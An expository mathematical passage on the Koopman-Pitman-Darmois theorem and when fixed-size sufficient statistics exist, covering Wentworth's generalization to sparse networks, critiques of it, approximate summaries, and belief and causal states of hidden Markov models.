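|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| θ = 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| θ = 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The determinant is 1.152, so no continuous summary of two numbers is sufficient for three or more crossings. We can rule out every fixed size by allowing x to be complex. As x approaches θ + i, the last term grows without bound while the corresponding terms for other centers stay finite. No combination of those terms can reproduce it, so every new center adds a dimension. This agrees with the earlier result that the minimal summary is the sorted sample.

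A mixture with an unknown weight also fails. Suppose each observation comes from a normal distribution centered at 1 with probability w and from one centered at −1 otherwise, both with σ = 1, and the record does not show which. Let L(x) be the first density divided by the second, which works out as e^(2x). With w = 0 as the reference,

r_w(x) = log( 1 − w + w·L(x) )

and the derivative is L′(x) divided by L(x) + (1−w)/w. Seen as a function of L, the denominator is zero at a different place for each w, so again every new parameter value adds a dimension. The likelihood is a polynomial in w with a root at 1/(1 − L(xᵢ)) for each observation other than zero, so it determines the whole sample apart from its order. The minimal summary is the sorted sample, although the unknown is a single number between 0 and 1. If the record did show where each observation came from, one count would be enough.

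### A range that moves with the parameter

If observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is a sufficient statistic. The proof fails at its first line in this case, because it takes the logarithm of the probability density, which is zero above θ, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Führer reports that Pitman worked out several such cases. If only the lower end of the range depends on θ, the sufficient statistic is the smallest observation. If both ends do, it is generally the smallest and largest observations together. If the lower end depends on θ and the distribution has an exponential form inside the range, it is the smallest observation together with a sum.

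Token sources can also have a range that depends on an unknown parameter. Suppose a log file lists item numbers drawn at random from 1 up to an unknown total. Predicting the next number requires only the largest number so far and how many numbers have been listed. But a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so in exact arithmetic a language model can only approximate the cut-off at the total, by making numbers above it very improbable. A machine that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero can reproduce the cut-off exactly.

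### Packing many numbers into one

Without some smoothness condition, limiting a summary to D numbers would not restrict how much it can hold. Dudley shows this with two numbers between 0 and 1. Alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which both can be recovered. The same method packs any finite sample into one number, which is then trivially sufficient.

The theorem excludes this encoding because it is not continuous. If the second number is 0 and the first rises from just under 0.5 to 0.5, the packed number jumps from about 0.409 to 0.5. But continuity does not restrict encodings of token data, because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a whole context can be read as the digits of a single number in base 50,000. The length of an embedding therefore does not by itself limit how many contexts it can distinguish.

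Precision limits how much a single number can store. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so one such number can distinguish all sequences of two tokens but not all sequences of three. For finite-precision machines, the size of a summary in bits is therefore more informative than its dimension.

Continuity alone does not rule out every way of packing several real numbers into one either. Dudley cites a 1964 result by J. L. Denny, who constructed continuous functions that turn any fixed number of real numbers into one and are one-to-one outside a set of probability zero. Such a function is a sufficient statistic in the ordinary sense, whatever family the data come from. This is why Dudley's version requires the factorization to hold at every sample, including those where Denny's function merges different data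 sets. The function would be useless on a real machine, because rounding its output would merge samples that are far apart, and no later calculation could separate them.

Another remedy is to require the summary to be locally Lipschitz, which is stronger than continuity. Near any point, the output of a locally Lipschitz function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, proved that for distributions that give positive probability to every interval of the real line, a locally Lipschitz summary consisting of one number can be sufficient only if the distributions form an exponential family. The usual layers of a neural network are locally Lipschitz, so networks that take real-valued measurements as input can easily meet this condition.

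### Weaker smoothness conditions

Dynkin (1951), in *Necessary and sufficient statistics for a family of probability distributions*, replaced Koopman's power series assumption with a much weaker one, that the densities have continuous derivatives. Under that condition, if a sufficient statistic holds less information than the sorted sample, the family must be exponential.

Dynkin's theorem needs its assumption about derivatives. Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, showed that the conclusion fails if the densities are only Lipschitz, a condition that permits kinks. Under this weaker condition, some families outside the exponential class have a continuous minimal sufficient statistic that holds less information than the sorted sample.

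If the summary is a single number, derivatives are unnecessary. Dudley's proof of that case, which goes back to Lawrence Brown in 1964, uses only continuity and the absence of gaps. Denny (1970), in *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces*, proved that the one-number theorem is equivalent to a statement about the equation

g(x₁) + g(x₂) = h( f(x₁, x₂) )

This is the first step of the proof above, applied to two observations. The single number f(x₁, x₂) must determine the sum of the evidence from each observation.

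Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and K. Pedersen extended the theorem in 1968 to observations with several coordinates each. Their version requires D to be smaller than the number of observations, not the number of coordinates. If only the first coordinate of each observation has anything to do with θ, then n numbers are sufficient for n observations whether or not the family is exponential. So a summary much shorter than the raw data isn't evidence of an exponential family when each observation has many coordinates, such as an image with a million pixels.

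By then, Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra had dropped a different assumption, that all observations have the same density. Führer praises their 1963 theorem for its precise conditions. John Wentworth's more recent extension of the theorem also allows each observation to have its own density.

### Finitely many hypotheses

If θ can take only m values, a summary of m−1 numbers is sufficient, whatever the densities look like. We choose one value as the reference and keep a running total of the log-likelihood ratio between each other value and the reference. These totals determine the posterior under any prior.

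Suppose we know that the center of the crossings is either 0 or 1. Then we only need to keep one total, to which each crossing x adds log( (1 + x²)/(1 + (x−1)²) ). With a thousand possible centers, 999 totals would be enough. This does not contradict the theorem, because any finite set of m distributions with the same range is an exponential family. Its data functions are the m−1 log ratios against one reference distribution, and each parameter value selects one of them, or none for the reference.

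A machine that stores θ as a 32-bit number can distinguish at most 4.3 billion values, so by this argument it never needs more than 4.3 billion totals. That summary has a fixed size but is useless in practice, because the sorted sample is shorter until there are billions of observations. But with a few well-separated hypotheses, the summary is much shorter than the sample. A predictor that only has to identify which of ten languages a text is in needs nine log ratios, provided it has a full model of each language.

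### Finite and countable data

The theorem also places no limit on independent draws from a finite alphabet. If there are K possible outcomes, the counts of all the outcomes are together sufficient, and the last count follows from the others if n is known. One of Dudley's exercises is to show that the distributions giving positive probability to every element of a finite set form an exponential family. Even the mixture with unknown weight has a fixed-size summary once a machine rounds the observations to a fixed list of values.

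When independent draws come from a finite alphabet, a fixed-size summary always exists, but it may be very large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 49,999 counts are enough. Text is not a series of independent draws, however, and these counts lose the order of the words. Treating each ten-token string as a single outcome would keep the order within each string, but there are about 10^47 such strings, far too many to keep a count for each.

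The theorem has a counterpart that does not mention dimension, for outcomes that form an infinite list, such as the whole numbers. *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) covers families that give every item on the list a positive probability. If such a family is not exponential, there is an infinite collection of samples, formed by combining values freely, on which no sufficient statistic can give two samples the same value unless they differ only in order. Changing the encoding cannot avoid this, because the result concerns which samples a summary must distinguish. Documents with no length limit also form an infinite list, so the result applies to collections of independent documents. Erling Andersen had proved a version for discrete data in 1970, for summaries whose values have a natural order and families with one data function.

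A summary that must keep samples distinct can still be small. Suppose the number of customers in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of unrelated events, with a mean of 1 in quiet hours and 2 in busy hours. The share of busy hours is unknown, and the record does not show which hours were busy. As with the two normal distributions, the likelihood determines the whole sample apart from its order. The minimal summary is therefore a set of tallies of the hours with no customers, one customer, two customers and so on. The number of tallies has no fixed limit, but in a thousand hours there will usually be no hour with more than nine customers, so ten tallies are enough.

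### Diaconis's paradox

In 1988 the statistician Persi Diaconis argued that statistics is useful only if it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret. But the theorem, he concluded, seems to allow this only if nature obeys "highly specialized laws which no one really believes" (quoted in the blog post *Sufficient statistic paradox*).

According to the post, Diaconis offered two ways around the theorem. One is to let the summary grow with the data, since the theorem applies only to summaries of fixed size. The stronger version of the theorem rules this out almost completely for smooth, real-valued data, because a continuous summary even one number shorter than the sample forces the family to be exponential. This approach can still work for discrete data, as the tally of customers shows.

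The more important way to keep the summary the same size is to accept one with approximately as much information as the data. For example, suppose we sort the crossings into eight bins that are equally likely when the center is at 0, and keep only the eight counts. If the true center is close to 0, in a large sample we lose about as much precision as we would by discarding 5 percent of the observations. With sixteen bins, the loss is about 1.3 percent. The theorem rules out a loss of exactly zero, but it doesn't imply a large one. The bins have to be in roughly the right place, because nearly all the crossings would land in one outer bin if the center were far away.

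Many statisticians already work this way. Approximate Bayesian computation, a method for models whose likelihood is too hard to calculate, simulates data for many parameter values and keeps the values whose simulated summaries are close to the summary of the real data. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* takes the theorem as strong evidence that such models have no low-dimensional sufficient statistics, so users of the method have to choose summaries that lose some information. *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. It defines an ε-sufficient embedding, which is exactly sufficient when ε is zero, and looks for the best fixed-length approximation when the family is not exponential.

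*A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) proposes no longer requiring one statistic to be good at every θ. It uses the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, which may be a different function of the data at each θ. For crossings with a center near 0, the score is the sum of 2x/(1 + x²), a single number that captures all the information about small departures from 0. But one has to know roughly where θ is before calculating this number. Keeping the score at every θ would amount to keeping the likelihood, which for the crossings means keeping the sorted sample.

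One can also start from the summary and choose a distribution to suit it. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) notes that exponential families have the greatest entropy, or uncertainty, among distributions that match given averages. Someone who has kept only the mean and variance can therefore adopt the normal distribution, which assumes the least beyond those two values. In some parts of physics, the actual distribution does seem to be one that suits a fixed-size summary. The notebook *Sufficient Statistics* describes a 1962 paper in which Benoit Mandelbrot derived the standard distribution of statistical mechanics from the requirement that a finite-dimensional sufficient statistic exist. When the chosen distribution is wrong, however, the summary cannot reveal the error. *Sufficient statistic paradox* points out that the mean and variance are sufficient if the data are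 normal but cannot show whether the data are normal.

*KPD is a weak obstruction*, an online essay, disputes the assumption of independence instead. It argues that an agent needs only a summary that ignores the order of the data. The first n power sums of a sample of n numbers (the sum of the values, of their squares, of their cubes and so on) determine the numbers but not their order. The essay then shortens this list by assuming that only the first few power sums matter for the inference. For independent draws from a smooth family that is not exponential, the theorem shows that this assumption is false once the sample has more observations than the shortened list has power sums.

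The essay is right that models without independence can have short summaries and heavy tails at once. Suppose one random scale factor applies to the whole sample, and each observation is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to this factor times an unknown s. With a suitable distribution for the factor, each observation taken alone follows Student's t distribution, which is heavy-tailed and not an exponential family. If the observations were independent draws from Student's t, a sufficient summary for s would have to be as long as the sample. Because they share the factor, the sum of their squares is sufficient for s at any sample size. However, this short summary also comes from an exponential family, because the observations are independent and normal once we know their shared standard deviation.

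## Applying the check to data that are unequal or interdependent

Observations are rarely independent and identically distributed outside statistics exercises. Scientists who estimate a physical constant combine readings from different instruments, each with its own kind of error. Someone studying a car measures its wheels, axles and engine once each. Weather stations a few miles apart record nearly the same weather. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes independent, identically distributed observations, so it covers none of these cases.

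John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalized the theorem to allow variables that differ from one another or interact, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. The generalized theorem has a weaker conclusion. If D numbers summarize everything that a large set of variables reveals about θ, nearly all the variables must follow an exponential form, but a limited number, called exception variables, need not.

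### Independent but unequal variables

Suppose 100 instruments each take one reading of an unknown θ. In 99 of them the errors are normal with σ = 1, and the last produces one of Fisher's crossings, centered at θ. The crossing and the sum of the normal readings are together sufficient for θ. The sum is a single number however many normal readings there are, but the crossing must be kept separately, which makes it an exception variable.

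For independent variables, Wentworth's theorem states that a summary of D numbers can be sufficient only if

p(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( η(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ) · Π p(xᵢ|θ₀) · Π p(xⱼ|θ)

Here i runs over the ordinary variables, j runs over at most D exceptions, and θ₀ is an arbitrary reference value. The vector η(θ) has at most D entries. Each ordinary variable may have its own data function gᵢ, but all of them share the same η(θ), so the values of gᵢ can be summed in one running total.

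The proof starts from the posterior. Since one can calculate the posterior from any sufficient statistic G, it must equal F(G(x)) for some function F. Taking log-odds against the reference value gives

log( π(θ|x)/π(θ₀|x) ) = log( p(x|θ)/p(x|θ₀) ) + log( π(θ)/π(θ₀) )

The last term comes from the prior and does not involve the data, so we can subtract it. Independence then splits the likelihood ratio into one term per variable:

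H(G(x)) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a list of numbers, one for each value of θ, and H is F after these changes. In a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, Wentworth studies equations of this kind, in which a sum of functions, each of only a few variables, depends on the data through just D numbers.

We make a table of derivatives with a row for each θ and a column for each variable. As in the original proof, the summary limits the rank of this table to D. We pick a sample x⁰ at which the rank is highest, then pick at most D columns that span all the others. We call the set of variables for those columns B. Each column depends only on its own variable, so changing a variable outside B leaves the columns of B unchanged. The rank can't go up, so the changed column must still lie in the same span. The derivative of every variable outside B is therefore always a combination of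 the same D or fewer functions of θ, and integrating it gives the exponential form. The variables in B are the exceptions, because changing one of them can change the span and the argument then fails.

Wentworth's statement of the theorem leaves out two conditions. The variables must have the same range of possible values for every θ, as the original theorem requires, and the functions must be differentiable, which the companion post assumes.

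### The gap between D and 2D

So far, the theorem shows that a summary of D numbers implies at most D exceptions and at most D running totals. The converse is weaker, because a summary built from that form has to store both the exceptions and the totals, which could take 2D numbers. In the example with 100 instruments, D is 2, so the theorem allows two exceptions and two totals, although one of each is enough.

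*The Additive Summary Equation* states that for independent variables the number of exceptions plus the number of totals need not exceed D, which closes the gap. The post leaves the proof to the reader, but the result follows from a theorem Richard Rado published in 1942. Each variable has a set of possible columns, one for each value it can take. Suppose we pick one column from each set so that as many as possible are linearly independent. Rado's theorem implies that the maximum number of independent columns equals the minimum of |B| + dim(U), where B is a set of variables and U is a space that contains every column of every variable outside B. The summary limits the maximum to D, so the minimum is also at most D.

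By this sharper count, if 50 of 10,000 independent readings are crossings and the rest are normal, any smooth sufficient summary needs at least 50 numbers.

With unequal variables, the summary can grow more slowly than the sample, whereas for identical, smooth, real-valued data it either stays the same size or grows as fast as the sample. Suppose each experiment measures one physical constant with normal error of known size, and a new constant first comes up at experiments 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The summary needs one total per constant, so a thousand experiments require 10 numbers and a million require 20. Wentworth expects real measurements to behave somewhat like this. The more we have measured about a car, the less often another measurement provides a new kind of information.

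Statisticians including Barankin and Maitra had worked on independent variables of this kind long before. In *Minimum sufficient statistics for a sequence of independent random variables*, Zhuravlev (1966) found a connection between the minimal sufficient statistics of a sequence of such variables and its density.

If the variables do share one density and D is smaller than n, there are no exceptions. At least one variable must be ordinary, so its density has the exponential form, and all the others have the same density. Wentworth points out that this is stronger than the usual statement of the theorem because it applies to a finite sample, not just an infinite sequence. However, Dudley's version and Hipp's 1974 theorem also need only one sample size.

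### Variables that interact

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, without ever forming a loop. A variable's parents are those with arrows into it, and its children are those it has arrows to. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

p(x|θ) = Π p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ, θ)

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once the values of the blanket are known, the rest of the network adds no information about the variable. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. The blanket of "burglary" contains "alarm", which is its child, and "earthquake", which is the alarm's other parent. "Earthquake" is included because, if the alarm is ringing, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

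The proof works as before, except that a column of the table now depends on its variable's whole blanket. To keep the chosen columns from changing, we must fix the variables in B and all of their blankets. Any factor that involves one of these variables may then be an exception, so exceptions cluster around the variables in B.

Let k be the size of the largest Markov blanket. Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below k²D. As an example, take a network wired like a logic circuit, in which each component has two inputs and feeds two others. Each blanket holds at most two parents, two children and two other parents of those children, so k = 6. With 10,000 variables and a summary of 10 numbers, there are fewer than 360 exceptions, and more than 96 percent of the variables must take the exponential form. (The bound is slightly too low for some networks. The worst case is k² + 1 exceptions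 for each variable in B, which would raise 360 to 370.)

Counting the clusters directly often gives a lower figure. In the circuit, a variable and its blanket form a group of 7, and these have at most 8 children outside that group, so each cluster has at most 15 exceptions.

| Network of 10,000 variables | Largest blanket | Exceptions when D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each variable depending on the one before | 2 | At most 40 |
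| Circuit with two inputs and two outputs per component | 6 | At most 150 |
| One variable with arrows to all the others | 9,999 | Possibly all 10,000 |

The last row shows how a single highly connected variable can make the theorem vacuous. The hub is in the blanket of every other variable, so it has to be held fixed whichever variables B contains, and every factor involves it.

The theorem's conclusion is false here, so a better proof would not help. Suppose the hub h is a random number between 0 and 1, and each of the other 9,999 variables is normal with σ = 1 and mean e^(θh). Two numbers, h and the sum of the others, are sufficient for θ. But the log-likelihood multiplies the sum by e^(θh), which is a different function of θ for every h, and these functions cannot all be written as linear combinations of a finite list. So none of the 9,999 factors has the form that the theorem describes.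 If we treat h as known, they all have that form, but their natural parameter changes with h.

Text has this problem in an extreme form. A language model computes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, and each token may depend on every token before it, so a token's blanket can be the entire rest of the text. Tokens are also discrete, while the theorem is about continuous variables, so the theorem implies nothing about text modeled this way.

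Whether a system counts as sparse also depends on which variables we use to describe it. A row of particles that each interact only with their neighbors is sparse if the variables are positions, but can be densely connected if the variables are combinations of many distant positions. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) make a similar criticism of Wentworth's research as a whole in their review, *Natural Abstractions*. They note that there is no theory yet for choosing the right variables.

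### A repair, and an extension to undirected networks

The proof in *The Additive Summary Equation* has a gap when variables interact. Take a chain of numbers between 0 and 1 whose joint density is proportional to exp( θ·(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + …) ). The sum in the exponent is sufficient, so D is 1. But if we write the chain as a Bayesian network, each conditional density also includes a normalizing factor, which depends on θ and on the previous variable in a complicated way. In the full product, part of the previous variable's density cancels this factor. But if the edge of a cluster of exceptions falls between the two variables, the ordinary factors keep a piece that is not of exponential form. The proof does not account for this piece when it separates the ordinary terms from the exceptions.

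We can fix this by subtracting from each exceptional term the value it takes when the variables in B and their blankets are set to their values in x⁰, and adding that value to the ordinary terms. The resulting total lies in the right span, and the clusters are no larger than before. The exceptional factors are no longer the original conditional densities, but they involve the same variables.

Chan, Lang and Jenner stated the generalized theorem formally and gave a proof, though some regularity conditions still need to be clarified. They say nobody else had done this in the year and a half since Wentworth posted the theorem. Their version applies to any distribution that is a product of functions of a few variables each. This includes Bayesian networks and also Markov random fields, in which connections have no direction and each function covers a group of variables that are all directly connected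 to one another.

For example, a 100 by 100 grid of magnets, where each magnet affects only its immediate neighbors, has 19,800 neighboring pairs, and each pair contributes one function to the product. Together, a magnet and its four neighbors belong to at most 16 of these pairs, so with a summary of 10 numbers there are at most 160 exceptions, less than 1 percent of the total.

### Does the theorem assume what it should explain?

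Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that the theorem's conclusion is a fairly shallow consequence of a very strong assumption, namely that a short summary G exists. He wanted to know why the world so often permits short summaries and how to find them, and thought that anyone who assumes G exists has already assumed most of the answer.

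Wentworth had taken the theorem to mean that if the unknown θ is small, the exponential form follows and local observations can be summarized compactly. Soares replied that the result depends on the existence of G, not on the size of θ. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap in the theorems and admitted to repeatedly confusing the two conditions.

Soares is right that a small unknown does not guarantee a small summary. The center of the crossings, for example, is a single number, but the smallest sufficient summary is the whole sorted sample. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly point out that none of Wentworth's theorems on abstraction shows that the summaries in question have few dimensions.

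The theorem is more useful for ruling summaries out. Someone with a model of a system can count the factors that break the exponential form, as with the 50 crossings above, and get a lower bound on the size of any smooth exact summary.

### The failed step to maximum entropy

Wentworth wanted the theorem for a larger project, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that many different minds learn to summarize the world in similar ways. He hoped that, given such a summary, the remaining details would follow a maximum-entropy distribution, the most uncertain one that matches a set of averages. These distributions are exponential families, which would make the summaries much easier to find and calculate with.

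The plan was to take a system in some state x⁰ and repeatedly redraw one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. After many rounds, the system reaches a final state x, which has lost information that only one variable held but keeps information that many variables share. Wentworth proposed to apply the generalized theorem with x⁰ as the parameter θ and the surviving information as the summary. That would require the surviving information to fit into a few numbers and the distribution of x given x⁰ to factor over a sparse network.

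Wentworth announced a proof in 2022, but the argument for the sparse factorization was wrong. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth then gave 80 percent odds that the whole maximum-entropy statement is false.

The plan also conflicts with the condition that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. In Wentworth's sketch, the final state always has the same surviving information as the initial state. Two initial states that differ in this information therefore lead to sets of possible final states that do not overlap, so the log-odds in the first step of the proof are undefined.

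Wentworth also gave an informal argument about information that passes from one part of a system to the next. Each step mixes distributions, and mixing never lowers entropy on average, so one might expect the entropy to rise to the maximum that the conserved quantities allow. Wentworth checked this by computer on small systems and found that it worked. But the argument does not rule out that the entropy could level off below that maximum.

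*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) gives a valid but narrower derivation of the exponential form. It starts with an exchangeable sequence and conditions it on the averages of chosen functions of the data. Predictions for further observations then follow an exponential-family distribution, the one closest to the starting distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those with the required averages. One of its examples is a puzzle by the physicist E. T. Jaynes about a die whose long-run average is 4.5 instead of 3.5. The probabilities rise from about 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six, with each face about 1.45 times as likely as the face before it. However, someone has to choose the averages first. Wentworth needed to show that the information a physical system preserves takes the form of averages, and this result does not show that.

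### Small violations

Real systems rarely have exact summaries or exactly sparse connections, so it matters whether the theorem still nearly holds when its conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth expects that a distribution with an approximate short summary will approximately fit the exponential form, because the methods in the proof are smooth, but does not prove this. Wentworth later acknowledged having underestimated how hard it is to extend this line of work to finite approximations.

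The claim is false without a further condition. The smoothness condition rules out packing many numbers into one by alternating their digits, but one can replace each jump in the packed number with a very steep, smooth ramp. Except in the rare samples that land on a ramp, one can still recover every observation from the packed number to as many digits as one likes. A smooth one-number summary can therefore keep almost all the information in three crossings, or any other sample of fixed size, while the family remains far from exponential over a wide range of centers.

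A correct approximate theorem would have to limit how steep the summary can be, or how precisely anyone can read it. The locally Lipschitz condition in Hipp's theorem is not enough, because it sets no upper limit on the steepness and the ramps satisfy it.

### Changing the likelihood instead

Other authors keep a summary of fixed size and change the rule for learning from data. *KPD is a weak obstruction* does this by changing the measure of entropy. The usual maximum-entropy method finds the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a starting distribution, among those with given averages of chosen functions. The essay uses other f-divergences instead, which average a convex function of the ratio between two distributions. The solutions still depend on the data only through the chosen functions, but some are power laws, which have much heavier tails than the normal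 distribution. The variables in these models are identically distributed but not independent.

A reader of the essay asked how anyone could recognize a real system that such a distribution should describe, since many other distributions also have sufficient statistics. The author answered that power laws are common in nature and that f-divergences are the largest class with certain desirable properties. That is a reason to want heavy-tailed models, but a modeler can't use it to choose which f-divergence suits a given system.

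Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, keep the observations independent but replace the ordinary likelihood with a generalized one. They call a statistic sufficient for a generalized likelihood if any two samples with the same value of the statistic have generalized log-likelihoods that differ by an amount that does not depend on θ. This is the usual definition of sufficiency when the likelihood is the ordinary one.

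Their main example is a Student distribution with density proportional to

(1/σ) · [ 1 + (x−μ)²/(3σ²) ]^(−2)

The ordinary log-likelihood sums the logarithm of this density over the sample, and the logarithms do not combine into a few totals. The alternative, from work by Jones and colleagues on estimates that resist outliers, sums a power of the density and then takes the logarithm. With the power −1/2, each observation contributes a multiple of 1 + (x−μ)²/(3σ²). This is quadratic in x, so the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are enough, whatever the sample size. Gayen and Kumar prove that the families with fixed-size summaries under such likelihoods are power-law versions of exponential families.

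A new likelihood can also require a longer summary. Suppose each observation is the number of successes in two trials. The total number of successes is sufficient under the ordinary likelihood, but under another of the Jones likelihoods, one needs at least two of the proportions of zeros, ones and twos.

These summaries are sufficient for a particular method of estimation, but not for the posterior, which still depends on the whole Student sample. In the Student example, maximizing the alternative likelihood gives the sample average as the estimate of μ, with variance 3σ²/n. The variance of the best estimates from the full sample approaches 1.5σ²/n as n grows, so someone who keeps only the two totals needs about twice as many observations to estimate μ equally well.

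## Finding the summary for a process with hidden states

A coin keeps the same bias from one flip to the next, but many sources change over time. An engine wears out, a fever breaks, and a text moves on to another subject. For such a source, the predictor has to predict future observations rather than estimate a fixed parameter, and it has to revise its summary after every observation.

### Hidden Markov models and belief updating

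A hidden Markov model describes a changing source with a finite set of states that the observer cannot see. At each step the source emits a symbol and moves to a next state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The model consists of one table for each symbol x, where the entry T^(x)ᵢⱼ is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.

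A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Let bᵢ be the probability that the source is now in state i. The probability that it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j is then bᵢ·T^(x)ᵢⱼ. Adding this up over i and dividing by the total probability of x gives the new belief:

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ·T^(x)ᵢⱼ / P(x), where P(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢ·T^(x)ᵢₖ

The denominator P(x) is also the probability the observer assigned to x before the symbol arrived. The update uses only the old belief and the new symbol, so the observer can discard the record of past symbols.

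Suppose a source has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B; otherwise it emits a 0. The observer starts from even odds and sees a 1. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the 1 is 0.4/0.55, or 0.727. The source may have changed state since then, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. The next symbol is therefore a 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.682 + 0.3 × 0.318 = 0.641.

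| Record so far | Belief in A | Next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 0, 1 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| 1, 0 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 0, 0 | 0.179 | 0.390 |

For a coin with unknown bias, the two records with a single 1 would be equivalent. Here the later symbol affects the belief more, because the source has had less time to change since then. For the same reason, a symbol's effect shrinks as more symbols arrive. The belief is 0.682 after a first symbol of 1 and 0.278 after a first symbol of 0. If five 1s follow, the beliefs become 0.849 and 0.841.

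*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* defines a belief state more broadly, as any function of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, whether or not it is a distribution over hidden states.

### Causal states

Unlike the belief state, which depends on the modeler's choice of hidden states, the causal state depends only on the probabilities of the symbols. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other.

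One example is a source whose 1s always come in pairs. In state A, it emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. Once a 0 has appeared, there are two causal states, and which one applies depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. No fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to determine the state, because a run of 1s can be longer than the window.

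Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that, for stationary processes (those whose probabilities do not change over time) with discrete symbols, the causal states are the unique minimal summary for predicting the whole future. They compared the causal states with any other summary that predicts equally well. If the other summary gave the same label to pasts from two causal states, its prediction would be a blend of two different distributions. A blend has more entropy than its parts have on average, so that summary would predict worse. Its label must therefore determine the causal state. If it also has no more entropy than the causal states, the causal state determines its label too, so the two summaries group pasts in the same way and differ only in their labels. These conclusions hold except on a set of pasts with total probability zero.

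Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that the causal states are minimal only for predicting the whole future. A summary that predicts only a fixed number of steps can be smaller, as in the three-coin example.

A predictor may also have to remember more bits than the past and the future share. Suppose a source emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability after a 1, and always emits a 1 after a 0. The causal state is the last symbol, which is a 0 one time in three, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. Yet the past carries only 0.252 bits of information about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the entropy of the causal state is never less than the information the past carries about the future, and that the two are equal only if the future determines the causal state.

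### When beliefs and causal states differ

Pasts that lead to the same belief give the same predictions, so the causal state can always be calculated from the belief. The belief can't always be calculated from the causal state, because different beliefs can give identical predictions. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give an extreme example with two hidden states, A and B. In one version, both states emit heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, a source in state B moves to A with probability 2/3, and after tails, a source in state A moves to B with probability 2/3. Otherwise the source stays in its current state. Starting from a belief of 1/2 in A, one head raises it to 5/6 and a second raises it to 17/18. Infinitely many beliefs are possible, but they all give the same prediction, a fair coin, so there is only one causal state.

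For the source that stays in its state with probability 0.9, the two summaries are the same. If b is the belief in A, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.5b, so different beliefs always give different predictions.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives a general test for redundant beliefs. For each string of symbols, we list the probability of that string from each hidden state. Two beliefs are equivalent if multiplying their difference entry by entry with each list, then adding up the products, gives zero for every string. In the fair-coin example, the entries in each list are equal, so all beliefs are equivalent. For the source with 0.8 and 0.3, the list for the string "1" is (0.8, 0.3), so no two different beliefs are equivalent.

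### How a few hidden states produce infinitely many summaries

For the source with paired 1s, an observer who knows the model always holds one of four beliefs about the current state. Before the first 0, the observer's probability for state A alternates between 2/3 and 1/2. From the first 0 onward, the observer knows the state for certain, because the current state and the symbol emitted together determine the next state. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls this property unifilarity. *Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states always have it, but the hidden states of a model need not.

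Without it, the number of causal states is usually infinite. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that even simple hidden Markov models can require an uncountable set of beliefs. The source that stays in the same state with probability 0.9 is one such model. Observing a 1 never makes the state certain, and the state may change afterward. In the long run, the belief in A can come arbitrarily close to any value between 0.134 and 0.851.

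Fractals arise because each symbol maps the whole set of beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Suppose the source that emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B stays in its state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. In the long run, the belief in A is then between 0.535 and 0.554 after a 1, and between 0.436 and 0.452 after a 0, with a gap between the two ranges. A smaller gap splits each range according to the symbol before, and still smaller gaps split the resulting pieces, without end. When the probability of staying is 0.9, the two ranges overlap, so there is no gap and the beliefs don't form a fractal.

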